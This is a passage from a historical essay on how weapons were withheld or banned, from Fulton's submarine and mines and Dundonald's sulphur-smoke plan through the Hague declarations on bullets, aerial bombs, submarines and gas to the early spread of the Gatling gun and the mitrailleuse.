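Napoleon Bonaparte, then ruling France as First Consul, asked to see the submarine in September 1801. Fulton replied that it had leaked badly, so he had taken it apart and sold the metal. He also refused to show his drawings to a committee of engineers, partly because the enemy might learn of them and partly because he regarded the invention as his property. Bonaparte did not answer Fulton's last appeal and reportedly called him a swindler.

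Fulton's own secrecy probably did as much as official conservatism to keep the submarine out of the French navy. He was asking the government to pay for a boat that no longer existed, based on drawings he would not let its engineers see. Parsons blames the rejection on officials' unreasoning dislike of anything new, and there was some of that. The naval prefect at Brest approved the trials but objected that going down with such a boat was no death for a military man.

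### The British offer

The British took Fulton more seriously. In June 1803 the Admiralty secretly warned five admirals that the *Nautilus* could stay under water for seven hours and travel at two and a half miles an hour, slightly more than Fulton had reported. The government also sent an agent to Paris, who told him that ministers wanted him "out of France and in England".

Fulton asked for £10,000 to come to London and £100,000 for the invention, a sum he considered the value of one first-rate warship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Catamaran Expeditions* (1944) argues that these terms were less greedy than they look, because Fulton believed he had the most powerful naval weapon of the age. The foreign secretary, Lord Hawkesbury, refused to pay so much for an untested device but promised generous treatment. Fulton reached London in May 1804.

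A commission that included Sir Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, and the chemist Henry Cavendish reported on the submarine within weeks. They accepted that he could build one but thought it impossible to use to advantage. Fulton complained that they had not asked how it worked. Pitt nevertheless signed a contract with him in July for attacks with mines:

- Fulton received £200 a month, and the government paid for his equipment.
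- He would earn £40,000 if he destroyed an enemy ship and commissioners agreed that the method could be used against whole fleets. He could also earn it if the government dropped the plan but arbitrators found it practical, less risky and more effective than existing methods.
- For fourteen years he would receive a share of the value of the ships his mines destroyed.
- He agreed to withdraw the plans he had left with a friend for the American government, and to tell nobody his methods during those fourteen years.

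Boats carried Robert Fulton's mines against the French invasion fleet at Boulogne in October 1804. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Letters from Robert Fulton to Thomas Mullet & Co* calls the attack a limited success. Another attempt a year later did no better. A naval captain said he would happily eat dinner above such a mine. Shortly afterward, on 15 October 1805, Fulton attacked the *Dorothea*, an anchored 200-ton brig, near Deal to prove that the explosive was strong enough. Two boats released a pair of mines joined by a rope, and the tide carried them under the hull. One held 180 pounds of powder and a clockwork timer. The explosion lifted the brig about six feet and broke her in two, and within twenty seconds only wreckage was left.

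Six days later Nelson destroyed much of the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar, and the danger of invasion receded. Pitt died in January 1806. In May the new government told Fulton that it would have nothing to do with his submarine, and in August arbitrators considered his claim to the £40,000. They agreed that a mine could sink a ship of the line. Captain Hamilton, one of the government's two arbitrators, admitted that he would not sail through a channel containing 200 mines. But he thought storms would wash them ashore, ships could sweep them up with cables, and the enemy might hang the men who laid them. The arbitrators ruled against Fulton within an hour of his leaving the room.

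### Whether Britain held back the submarine

There is some evidence that Britain deliberately suppressed Fulton's work. The Admiralty was alarmed, the agent said openly that he wanted Fulton out of France, and the contract bound Fulton to silence. Parsons concludes that Britain's only benefit from the arrangement was keeping him away from the enemy. The arrangement was cheap. Fulton received about £13,400 for himself and £11,350 for expenses, which together were slightly less than the yearly cost of keeping one ship like *Victory* in service in the 1760s.

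But Pitt did not act as if he wanted to keep Fulton's weapons secret. He sent the mines into action against the French, who could recover any that failed to explode. The government also refused to pay Fulton for his silence, though it surely would have paid if it had believed the submarine could destroy its navy. In December 1805 he had asked for £60,000 and £2,400 a year for life, with the annuity to stop if he broke his promise. In September 1806 he read a last offer to Lord Grenville, the new prime minister. He would remain neutral in return for an annuity that would end if France or any other country used such weapons against Britain. He also threatened to publish everything. Grenville replied that he could not yet say anything on the subject, and Fulton went home to America.

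Naval officers may also have disliked the weapon on moral grounds. Weapons and Warfare, a history website, quotes Vice-Admiral Sir George Berkeley, who thought people rejected the scheme less for its failure than for its "Baseness & Cowardice". Such disgust is hard to separate from self-interest in an officer whose career depended on large ships.

Events in America are better evidence that suppression mattered little. The United States had a small navy, good reason to fear Britain's, and free access to the inventor. Fulton blew up another brig in New York harbour in 1807, after two failures. In one, the mines did not explode because their gunlocks had turned upside down and spilled their priming powder. His 1810 pamphlet described his mines in detail and gave each member of Congress a chance to study them. Congress was not convinced, according to the Australian National Maritime Museum's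 catalogue entry for the pamphlet, *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions*.

Thomas Jefferson, by then a former president, was sympathetic. In a letter published by the Monticello museum, he told Fulton that no nation could justifiably rely on such an untested weapon alone. He thought a submarine was the most dependable way to attach mines and hoped Fulton had not given it up. But Fulton had put it aside for his steamboat. He never published his improved submarine design, which stayed in private hands in England until Parsons bought the manuscript in 1920.

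Later inventors built submarines without the withheld designs. The German engineer Wilhelm Bauer built one in 1850 that two men drove by treadwheel, and it sank in Kiel harbour the following year. Thirteen men died in trials of the hand-cranked Confederate submarine *H. L. Hunley* before it became the first submarine to sink a warship, in 1864, and was lost with its whole crew. Practical submarines arrived only towards the end of the century, when builders could use electric motors and batteries under water and petrol engines on the surface.

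Propulsion was the main obstacle for early submarines. A crew turning a crank could not catch a moving ship or make headway against a strong tide. The air supply limited how long a submarine could stay underwater, but Fulton had partly solved this with compressed air. Gunpowder was strong enough to break a wooden hull, although the firing mechanisms were unreliable and the crew had to place the charge almost by touch. Mines needed no engine and came into use much sooner than submarines. Russia laid them in the Baltic during the Crimean War of 1853–1856.

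British money may have kept Fulton from going back to the French for two years, but France had turned him down before the British approached him. The payments also can't explain what happened in the rest of the century. In 1899, when diplomats discussed banning submarines, Britain still had the same interest in holding them back.

### Lord Dundonald's sulphur smoke

Thomas Cochrane, a British naval officer who later became the tenth Earl of Dundonald, kept his weapon secret for much longer. In July 1811 he visited sulphur works in Sicily and noticed that the fumes rose with the heat but soon sank, killing plants and endangering animals far from the works. The next year he proposed to the Prince Regent, the future George IV, that the navy use this smoke to capture fortified ports. Crews would load old ships with charcoal and sulphur, bring them upwind of a fortress and set them alight. Troops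 would land once the fumes had overcome the garrison.

A secret committee under the Duke of York examined the plan. According to Cochrane's supporters, its members thought the smoke would work but feared that an enemy would copy it and use it against British ports and colonies. The government did not adopt the plan, and Cochrane promised to keep it secret. He lost his place in the Royal Navy after a fraud conviction in 1814, which he always disputed, and went on to command the navies of Chile, Brazil and Greece. These commands gave him good opportunities to break his promise, but he attacked strong Spanish fortresses in South America without using sulphur.

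Three officers reviewed the plans again in 1846–1847. They accepted that the smoke might be as powerful as he claimed, but advised against even testing it. Its first use would reveal the principle and the method, so Britain could not keep the weapon to itself. They also agreed that it would violate the principles of civilised warfare. They had no such objection to ordinary smoke for hiding ships.

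Dundonald offered the plan again during the Crimean War, when he was 78. In 1854 the government consulted the scientist Michael Faraday, who accepted that burning sulphur gives off intolerable fumes but doubted whether the plan would work on a large scale in the open air. Another committee rejected it. The following year Dundonald proposed to smoke the Russians out of the main forts at Sevastopol with 400 or 500 tons of sulphur and 2,000 tons of coke. By August 1855 the siege had lasted ten months, and the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, was ready to let him try. Palmerston wrote privately that if the plan failed, most of the ridicule would fall on Dundonald. The Russians abandoned the south side of the city in September, before Dundonald could try the plan.

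Palmerston's change of mind suggests that the moral objection was fairly weak. It held while Britain was at peace, but became much weaker once the smoke might save British and French soldiers. The fear that others would copy the weapon should also have been weaker in 1855, because Russia was already losing.

Dundonald's plans appeared in print in 1908, with the papers of Lord Panmure, Palmerston's war minister. Germany released chlorine at Ypres, in Belgium, seven years later. It is very unlikely that nearly a century of secrecy had delayed chemical war or that publication set it off. The general idea had never been secret, since besiegers had used sulphur fumes in ancient Greece, and other people proposed chemical weapons independently. In 1854 the British chemist Lyon Playfair suggested shells filled with a cyanide compound, and in 1862 a New York schoolteacher, John Doughty, suggested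 chlorine shells to the American government. Officials rejected both proposals. In 1899 governments agreed to a limited ban on gas shells.

Dundonald had no chemical industry that could supply liquid chlorine in steel cylinders, as the Germans did in 1915. About 150 tons of chlorine were enough for the attack at Ypres, whereas he had wanted thousands of tons of sulphur and coke for Sevastopol. Secrecy may have prevented a few experiments with sulphur smoke in the meantime, but there is no sign that it delayed the development of chlorine as a weapon.

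### Inventors who kept their designs to themselves

Some inventors withheld weapons without being asked. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, begins with Leonardo da Vinci, who wrote in the early sixteenth century that he would not publish his method of staying under water for a long time because of "the evil nature of men". He feared they would use it to sink ships with everyone aboard. The essay takes the method to be plans for submarines, but it could equally have been diving equipment. The note is genuine, although nobody knows whether the method worked. His silence had little effect, since the English writer William Bourne published the idea of a submarine in 1578.

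The essay's story about John Napier, the Scottish inventor of logarithms, is much less reliable. It says that he kept the details of a destructive new form of artillery secret and spoke on his deathbed against creating new weapons. The best-known version comes from Sir Thomas Urquhart, a writer fond of exaggeration, who published it 35 years after Napier's death. In a document from 1596, Napier offered new weapons for the defence of Britain, including artillery and devices for sailing under water. He did not hide his ideas at first, though he may have changed his mind later.

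The chemist Robert Boyle wrote in a seventeenth-century essay that "my love of Mankind" had made him conceal dangerous discoveries, including poisons and explosives, even from his closest friends. There is no good reason to doubt his sincerity, but nobody can check how dangerous the discoveries were or how soon other chemists made them.

Newspapers have also invented cases of suppression. In 1854 they reported that a French chemist had offered his government a suffocating liquid fire in 1839, and that the minister had refused it because there were already enough ways to kill people. They also claimed that another man had sold it to Russia, which had used it against the Turkish fleet at Sinop. No evidence supports the story, and the Russians' explosive shells are enough to explain why the ships burned.

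One person's silence can delay a weapon if nobody else is close to inventing it, but none of these cases shows that silence can do more than that. Fulton told Grenville that only four men, including himself, could provide his system to another country. Yet Bushnell had built a submarine and exploded charges under water 25 years before the *Nautilus*, and Bauer built one without Fulton's drawings. Fulton's silence about mines also depended on what he could get for it. He published his pamphlet on them less than four years after leaving London, with eight of the agreed fourteen years still to run.

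## International bans on new weapons, 1868 to 1907

From 1868 governments tried to ban some new weapons by treaty, so that each state gave up a weapon only if its rivals did too. The first of these agreements among many states, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, banned exploding bullets. Diplomats discussed gas, bombs dropped from the air, submarines and sea mines at two peace conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907. Russia also asked the 1899 conference to ban the introduction of any new firearms.

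### The St Petersburg Declaration

In the early 1860s the Russian army acquired a bullet for blowing up ammunition wagons. It exploded when it struck something hard. By 1867 there was a version that also exploded on soft targets, including people. Burning gas and fragments of the casing tore the wound open from inside. The Russian government offered to renounce the bullet if other states did the same, and invited them to a conference in 1868.

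Russia had selfish as well as humane reasons for wanting a ban. It had suffered some 256,000 casualties in the Crimean War, and infantry weapons were changing too fast for a poor country to keep up easily. A ban would spare it the cost of supplying its whole army with an expensive new bullet.

The declaration's preamble states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve this. It concludes that a weapon that needlessly worsens the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, goes beyond this aim and is contrary to the laws of humanity. An ordinary bullet already puts a man out of the fight, so making it explode inside him has no further military advantage. This reasoning gives no grounds for banning a weapon that only hits more men.

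Even the ordinary bullets that the conference left in use caused dreadful wounds. Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, dates a new era of gun violence to the 1850s, when armies adopted the Minié bullet. Finabel (2026), an organisation for cooperation between European armies, notes that the soft lead bullets of this period tended to deform and expand on impact.

The signatories of the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration renounced any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or filled with an inflammable substance. The limit worked well at the time because hardly any projectiles weighed close to 400 grams. A rifle bullet weighed only 30 or 40 grams, and most artillery shells weighed several kilograms. Nineteen states joined, nearly all of them European. Britain insisted that the promise cover only wars between the parties, which left the British army free to use exploding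 bullets in its colonies.

In the 1870s and 1880s, inventors filled the gap between bullets and artillery shells with small quick-firing cannon, including Maxim's enlarged machine gun. These guns commonly fired a 37 mm shell weighing about one pound, or 454 grams. Writers on artillery often say that the treaty fixed this size. The weight is consistent with that claim, but designers also needed a shell large enough to hold a useful explosive charge, so the weight alone doesn't prove that they were following the treaty.

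The limit did not last. In the First World War, airmen fired small explosive and incendiary bullets at hydrogen-filled airships. In the Second, German and Soviet soldiers shot exploding rifle bullets at each other on the Eastern Front. As Finabel notes, 20 mm cannon shells and explosive rounds for heavy machine guns are now common. Armies have followed a narrower rule more closely, and generally do not issue exploding bullets for shooting at people.

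### Russia's proposal to freeze new weapons

In August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, invited governments to discuss limiting armaments. Germany and Austria-Hungary were acquiring quick-firing field guns, and Russia could not easily afford to match them. Its war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, had first suggested a private bargain with Austria-Hungary to postpone the expense. A direct request might have revealed weakness, and Austria-Hungary might have refused to negotiate without its German ally, so Tsar Nicholas II's government proposed a general conference. Delegates from 26 states met at The Hague from May to July 1899.

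The Russian programme asked governments to freeze the size of their armies and military budgets, and to forbid any new kind of firearm, any new explosive and any gunpowder stronger than those already in use. It tried to stop military invention across a whole field before anyone knew what the inventions would be.

The debate on the first freeze shows how hard the second would have been. *The Peace Conference at The Hague*, an American delegate's 1900 account, reports that the Russian colonel Gilinsky wanted to hold peacetime troop numbers steady for five years. The German general Gross von Schwarzhoff replied that troop numbers alone were a poor measure of strength, because a state could greatly increase its power without adding a man. German law already required the army to grow until 1902 or 1903. Gilinsky conceded that colonial troops would need exceptions and that railways mattered, since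 a country that could move troops quickly to its frontier needed fewer of them.

Baron de Bildt, who represented Sweden and Norway, liked the idea but could not accept the terms. Much of the Swedish army still followed a system two centuries old, and a freeze would have stopped the country from modernising it. Every member of the military sub-committee except Gilinsky concluded that fixing troop numbers would be very difficult without regulating other parts of national defence. The conference then unanimously adopted a non-binding French resolution that a limit on military burdens was "greatly to be desired".

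A freeze on rifles and explosives had all these problems and some of its own. States were at different stages of rearmament, so a freeze would have left some with new rifles and others with old ones. Someone would also have had to decide when an improved rifle became a new one. A laboratory could develop a stronger powder in secret, and foreign governments might learn of it only in battle. According to *The Peace Conference*, a June 1899 report in New Zealand's Manawatu Herald, the British delegates were determined to keep their freedom of action on improved rifles. The conference expressed only a wish that governments would study the question of new types and calibres of rifles and naval guns, according to the Final Act published by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

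Neither the Russian programme nor the declarations of 1899 mentioned machine guns. The proposed freeze might have kept later models out of service, but not the Maxim guns that armies already owned. The principle of 1868 gave no grounds for banning them either, because a machine gun uses ordinary bullets to disable more men. In September 1898 British-led troops used Maxim guns and expanding bullets against the Mahdist army at Omdurman, in Sudan, and the public outcry that followed was about the bullets.

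### Expanding bullets

In the 1890s European armies adopted small, fast bullets with a hard metal jacket. These often passed through a man and left a narrow wound, and some surgeons called them "humanitarian". British officers fighting on the north-west frontier of India complained that the bullets did not stop a charging enemy. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, therefore made a bullet with an exposed lead tip that spread out on impact. *Bullets That Do Not Kill* (Abbenhuis, 2026) treats the quarrel over this bullet as part of a wider argument that decade about the new smokeless-powder ammunition.

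The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised expanding bullets at The Hague, although the Russian programme had not listed them. This followed a campaign that drew on experiments by Paul von Bruns, a surgeon at Tübingen. He had fired soft-nosed bullets into animal carcasses, with horrible results. British critics objected, correctly, that he had used German Mauser hunting bullets rather than the ones from Dum Dum. The Scottish surgeon Alexander Ogston added that the speed and weight of any modern bullet caused most of the damage.

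The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, then undermined his own case by arguing that Britain needed the bullet in its colonies because a "civilized" soldier stopped fighting when he was hit but a "savage" kept coming. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, argued instead that nobody had proved the bullet needlessly cruel. Every other delegation that voted supported the ban.

Most governments found it easy to vote for the ban on expanding bullets, since few armies besides Britain's used them. Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth, in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, attribute the ban largely to a media spectacle about British colonial warfare. British commentators suspected that rivals simply wanted to take away a useful British weapon. Both explanations could be true, because governments could please their newspapers and inconvenience Britain without losing anything themselves.

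Britain refused to sign the declaration against expanding bullets, but it went back to solid bullets for the Boer War of 1899–1902, and hardly any British newspaper defended expanding ones. Britain accepted the declaration in August 1907. The ban has since become one of the better-kept rules of war, and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court makes using expanding bullets a war crime. The United States never joined the declaration and holds that the bullets are illegal only if designed to cause superfluous injury.

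Lena Trabucco, a law and security scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, is less impressed, noting that many colonial powers read the ban as applying only to wars among Europeans and that it had no means of enforcement. The exception mattered a great deal to the people colonial armies were shooting, at a time when the same powers were also trying to keep modern rifles out of African hands. But the states at The Hague had agreed to a ban between European armies, and they mostly complied with it.

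Armies gave up little by complying with the ban on expanding bullets, because jacketed bullets penetrate cover better and are less likely to jam an automatic weapon. A breach is also easy to recognise from a captured cartridge, and any soldier can retaliate by cutting the tip off a bullet.

The ban may not have spared soldiers much pain. Germany soon introduced a light, pointed bullet that was legal under the ban but tended to tumble inside the body, and by 1914 the British surgeon W. F. Stevenson was mocking the idea that it was more humane than the bullets the conference had condemned. Police forces now commonly use expanding bullets because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander.

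### Bombs from balloons

The conference of 1899 also imposed a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" (reprinted in Putney, *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*). Delegates were giving up very little, because balloons drifted with the wind and could not be used to drop explosives accurately. But they expected steerable airships before long and wanted to reconsider the weapon then.

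By the second conference, in 1907, the ban had run out and the weapon looked much more promising. France, Germany and Italy, which had made the most progress in the air, opposed a general renewal. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban but now supported a second, because aircraft might threaten the protection its navy gave it, as Fulton's submarine had once seemed to. The conference adopted a renewed declaration, but too few major powers accepted it for it to matter. In November 1911 an Italian airman dropped bombs in Libya during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire.

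The delegates of 1907 also forbade attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns, and they meant this rule to be permanent. But almost every large city in a war had some troops or guns nearby, so attackers could treat it as defended even though those defenses could not reliably keep bombers away. By 1918 all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

Britain and Germany both began the Second World War hoping to avoid attacks on each other's cities, but restraint broke down again. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how German bombers strayed off target in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. The restraint was narrow from the start, since Germany had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam. But the episode shows that a rule that allows bombing near a city is fragile, because crews can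 break it by accident and the people they bomb cannot tell that it was a mistake.

### Submarines and mines

In 1899 Russia also proposed banning submarines. Britain was willing if every naval power agreed, but France, which had already built several, refused to give up a cheap defence against stronger fleets, as did the United States and some smaller navies.

States had not banned the submarine, so only the older law on attacking merchant ships restrained it. A warship had to stop a merchant ship and see the crew to safety before sinking it. A cruiser had the armour, guns and spare room to do this, but a submarine was cramped and had a thin hull, and even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it on the surface.

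German submarines nevertheless tried to follow the rules at first. In October 1914 the crew of *U-17* stopped the British steamer *Glitra* off Norway and let her sailors take to their boats before sinking her. Britain armed merchant ships and disguised warships as harmless traders, which made surfacing more dangerous. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, and in May one of its submarines sank the liner *Lusitania* without warning, killing nearly 1,200 people. American protests led Germany to restrict its attacks, but it abandoned the restrictions in February 1917, and the United States entered the war two months later.

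Britain could not retaliate in the same way, because its navy had already driven most German merchant ships from the sea. Germany risked making a new enemy by breaking the rule, but it did not risk an equal campaign against its own trade. Fear of retaliation had much less effect here than it later had with gas.

Naval powers wrote the same rule into a treaty in 1930 and repeated it in a 1936 protocol, which Germany joined. Neither agreement made surfacing safer for submarines. A German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning on the first day of Britain's war in 1939, apparently because its commander mistook her for an armed ship, and Germany dropped the remaining limits over the following months. On 7 December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The Nuremberg tribunal later declined to base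 its sentence of Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, on breaches of these rules, partly because the British and American navies had done much the same.

According to *The Two Hague Conferences*, a committee at the 1907 conference spent more than two months on sea mines. Britain wanted strict limits to protect neutral shipping, while German delegates argued that these would cripple small fleets. The compromise required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control, and anchored mines to become harmless if they broke loose. It also forbade laying mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop trade, but a commander could evade this rule by claiming another purpose as well.

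The British delegate, Sir Ernest Satow, complained that a belligerent could still mine the high seas. Baron Marschall von Bieberstein replied for Germany that the conference should avoid rules that might prove impossible to keep in war, because breaking them would weaken respect for law generally. He was defending German freedom to lay mines, but his argument proved right about submarines. His assurance that German officers would always obey "the unwritten law of humanity" is hard to take seriously given German conduct from 1915 onward.

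### Gas from 1899 to 1945

The declaration on gas covered projectiles whose "sole purpose" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Armies had no such shells in 1899. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, objected that nobody could yet show the shells would be cruel or indecisive. He also argued that it was inconsistent to object to choking men with gas when every navy was prepared to drown them by torpedoing a ship at night. The United States refused to join. Britain did not accept the declaration until 1907, when it also accepted the one on bullets.

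The declaration covered only projectiles, so it did not apply when German troops at Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine on 22 April 1915 and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Lamberth and Scharre therefore call the attack technically allowable. That is too generous, given that the conference's 1899 regulations for land war separately forbade "poison or poisoned weapons". German officials also defended the attack by pointing to earlier French use of tear gas grenades.

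The better explanation for the attack is military. The western front had been deadlocked for months, nobody knew how effective gas would be, and the Germans hoped it might break the line. The surprise attack opened a local gap, but they had too few reserves ready to exploit it. Britain retaliated with chlorine at Loos in September, and both sides soon began using gas shells, which the declaration had plainly banned. The usual estimate is that gas killed about 90,000 people, a small share of the war's deaths, and injured more than a million.

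The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap by banning the use of poisonous gases in war however an army released them. It did not ban making or storing gas, and reservations by Britain, France and the Soviet Union turned it into a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke the protocol in Ethiopia in 1935–1936, spraying mustard gas from aircraft on soldiers and villagers who had no masks. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas repeatedly in China from 1937.

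The major armies in Europe entered the Second World War with masks and large stocks of poison gas, but almost never used the gas in battle. German authorities, however, used poison gas to murder millions of Jews and other prisoners in the death camps.

### Schelling's explanation of "no gas"

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained the restraint between armies through focal points, simple and visible lines that rivals can settle on without detailed agreement. He had asked people how they would meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. Each expected the other to think of it too, although it had no special merit as a meeting place.

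Schelling thought that "no gas" worked in the same way during the war. Enemies who accepted some gas would have had to agree on how much, where and against whom, when they could not negotiate and had good reason to distrust each other. Using none was the only limit both sides could recognise without discussion. The protocol helped by making that limit familiar, even to governments that did not trust treaties. This also explains much of why gas differed from submarines and bombers, for which the rules allowed some attacks and forbade others.

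A sceptic would reply that generals did without gas because it was of little use to them. Masks had made it far less deadly by 1918. It also depended on the wind and could slow an advancing army by contaminating the ground ahead. Lamberth and Scharre themselves conclude that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. They contrast gas with nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but have not been given up by states.

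Limited usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because Italy and Japan found gas useful against people who had little protection and could not retaliate with gas. Germany also made some 12,000 tons of tabun, a nerve agent that can kill through the skin and lacked some of the weaknesses of the older gases. The Allies did not know about tabun, but Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies probably had nerve agents too.

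Britain weighed both considerations in July 1944, when German flying bombs were falling on London and Winston Churchill asked his military planners to study a gas attack on Germany "in cold blood". They advised that it would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate, and he dropped the idea. The United States kept gas close to the front in case the Germans used it first. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and blew up an American ship carrying mustard gas, which killed dozens of sailors. Neither side treated the accident as the start of gas warfare, perhaps because both preferred to avoid it.

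These explanations fit together fairly well. Gas had low military value, so states gave up little by keeping the ban. The prospect of a reply in kind discouraged them from breaking it, and "no gas" was simple enough for each side to know what counted as a violation. James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which Lamberth and Scharre cite, supports the explanation based on retaliation. He found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that one-sided restraint was rare. A clear rule would therefore have done little for the Ethiopians in 1935, who could not threaten to use gas themselves.

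Early bans that failed may still have helped later ones. The declaration of 1868 gave opponents of the dum-dum bullet an argument in 1899, and a gas ban that governments had already accepted once was probably easier to revive in 1925. Lamberth and Scharre think that regulations build on earlier ones, and trace modern chemical bans to ancient rules against poison. But the experience of gas between 1915 and 1918 was a much more obvious motive for the Geneva Protocol than a declaration that had failed in the war, and public horror might have produced a ban without the earlier declaration. Early bans did even less to help later rules on air attack. States did not agree on a full set of rules for bombing targets on land until 1977, seventy-eight years after the first declaration on balloons.

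## The machine gun, 1861 to 1914: why it spread when it did

No treaty restricted the machine gun before 1914, and its makers would sell it to almost any government. Yet the large European armies did not give machine guns to all their regular infantry until the last years before the First World War, about half a century after Richard Gatling patented his hand-cranked gun in 1862. France tried to hold the weapon back by developing a rapid-firing gun in secret before its war with Prussia in 1870. Elsewhere, the delay was due to the guns themselves and to armies that were slow to buy them.

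### Gatling's gun

Gatling was already known for his farm machinery. He designed his gun in 1861, the first year of the American Civil War, to defend buildings, causeways and bridges, according to ibiblio's *Billinghurst Requa Battery*, part of a history of the machine gun written for the US Navy. His first model leaked gas where the chamber met the barrel. In 1865 he fixed the leak by loading metal cartridges straight into the barrels.

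One man aimed the gun and turned the crank while another kept the feeder on top full. The crank rotated six barrels around a central shaft. Behind each barrel was a bolt, the sliding part that closes the rear of a gun. Each barrel went through the same steps once per rotation:

1. A cartridge dropped from the feeder into a groove behind the barrel.
2. A fixed spiral track pushed the bolt forward, and the bolt pushed the cartridge into the barrel.
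3. When the barrel reached the lower right of the circle, a spring drove a striker into the cartridge and fired it.
4. The track pulled the bolt back, and a hook on the bolt dragged out the empty case, which fell clear.

Each barrel of the Gatling gun fired only once per rotation, so it had time to cool. Gatling's company advertised 300 to 500 shots a minute, but at a trial in Vienna the gun barely reached 200 because the ammunition fitted badly. By 1876 a lighter five-barrelled model could sustain 700 shots a minute. The gun was also durable. In October 1873 the US Navy fired 100,000 cartridges through one gun in three days, including 63,600 in one day without cleaning the barrels.

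Gatling later gave a humane reason for inventing his gun. In a letter that American Heritage quotes, he recalled watching troops leave Indianapolis in 1861 and return wounded, sick or dead, and said that most of those who died had died of illness. He thought a gun that could "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely remove the need for big armies, so fewer men would be exposed to disease. His argument in the letter was about the number of soldiers, though American Heritage counts him among the inventors who hoped to discourage war by making it more terrible.

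He was right about the illness, which killed roughly twice as many Union soldiers as combat did. But he wrote the letter twelve years after the war, when his company had been selling guns abroad for about a decade. During the war he had told President Lincoln that the gun was an act of Providence for putting down the rebellion. He also overlooked that a general whose gunners could each do the work of a hundred men could safely send the other ninety-nine home only if his enemy did the same. Otherwise the general would do better to keep them and buy more guns. European armies kept growing for the rest of the century.

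Gatling did not try to hide the design. He published illustrated descriptions, and in October 1863 he wrote to a French artillery officer, suggesting that he show the drawings to Emperor Napoleon III. The French asked to buy one gun for tests, but the sale failed because Gatling refused to sell fewer than a hundred. Soon afterwards the American government banned arms exports. The ban ended after the war, so it can have kept the gun from France for only a few years.

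### The mitrailleuse

France already had its own project, the mitrailleuse, named after the French word for grapeshot. The artillery officer Jean-Baptiste Verchère de Reffye adapted this Belgian invention for the French army and began making it in 1865 at Meudon, outside Paris. Napoleon III paid for much of the work from secret funds.

Reffye's gun had 25 barrels in a fixed bundle. The crew dropped in a steel block holding 25 cartridges, closed the breech with one crank and fired the barrels in quick succession with another. Then they opened the breech and changed the block. A good crew could fire four or five blocks a minute, or 100 to 125 shots. The gun and its carriage weighed about 855 kilograms.

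The French army tried hard to keep the gun secret. During trials near Versailles in 1868, crews fired from inside tents so that spies could not see the guns. Finished guns were taken to storage under tarpaulins with an armed escort, and only the men who worked on them could see or handle them. At the same time, French newspapers printed fantastic stories about the weapon. According to ibiblio, this publicity was meant to frighten Prussia, which had defeated Austria in 1866 with the help of a fast-loading rifle.

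The French gunners and generals who would have to use the mitrailleuse therefore knew the least about it. Foreign governments had accurate information, and ibiblio claims that the Prussians had prepared countermeasures, though the evidence for this is thin. Prussian infantry did spread out when they first met the gun, at Saarbrücken on 2 August 1870, but the Chassepot, the excellent French breech-loading rifle, already gave them good reason to. Prussian artillerymen did make a point of destroying mitrailleuses wherever they saw them.

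France had 190 mitrailleuses ready for service when the war began. At Wissembourg on 4 August, a battery set up on a bare knoll in full view of the Prussian artillery. Shells blew up one of its ammunition wagons and mortally wounded the French commander, General Douay, and the battery withdrew. Two weeks later, at Gravelotte, mitrailleuses placed among the infantry behind a clump of trees caused heavy Prussian losses. The French had little time to learn from this success. By early September the Prussians had captured nearly half the guns at Sedan and trapped most of the others in the besieged city of Metz.

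ibiblio concludes that the French "were defeated by their own secrecy", because they never matched the gun's design to practical tactics. British experience gives this some support. Britain tested the Gatling openly at Shoeburyness, on the Essex coast, against a wide range of other weapons. The testers concluded that it was no match for certain field guns but would be a useful supplement to them. French officers who had watched a trial like that might have been less willing to place mitrailleuses in the open opposite Prussian cannon. They might also have noticed that a crew could not see where its bullets were landing at long range, and that the 25 bullets flew too close together. At Forbach on 6 August, four of them hit the same Prussian general.

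But ignorance of the gun does not explain the tactics, because Reffye, who knew it better than anyone, wanted crews to use it as a replacement for grapeshot at 1,000 to 2,500 metres, beyond rifle range. The army's official name for it meant "cannon that fires bullets". The United States tested and bought the Gatling openly, and still treated it as a kind of cannon for thirty years.

Poor doctrine was probably the main reason the mitrailleuse performed badly, and secrecy made the problem worse by leaving crews without practice and giving officers no chance to find the mistake in peacetime. Neither explains why France lost the war, because it never had as many as 200 mitrailleuses in action at one time, compared with about 100,000 Chassepot rifles.

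The gun's failure also hurt the reputation of other rapid-firing weapons. The American general William Hazen, who observed the war, reported that the Germans held the mitrailleuse in contempt and that it would hardly become a permanent weapon. Bavaria's own multi-barrelled gun had jammed and overheated, which added to the German army's dislike of such weapons for many years. The mitrailleuse's public failure may therefore have slowed the spread of the machine gun more than France's secrecy about it did.

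### Why armies bought so few hand-cranked guns

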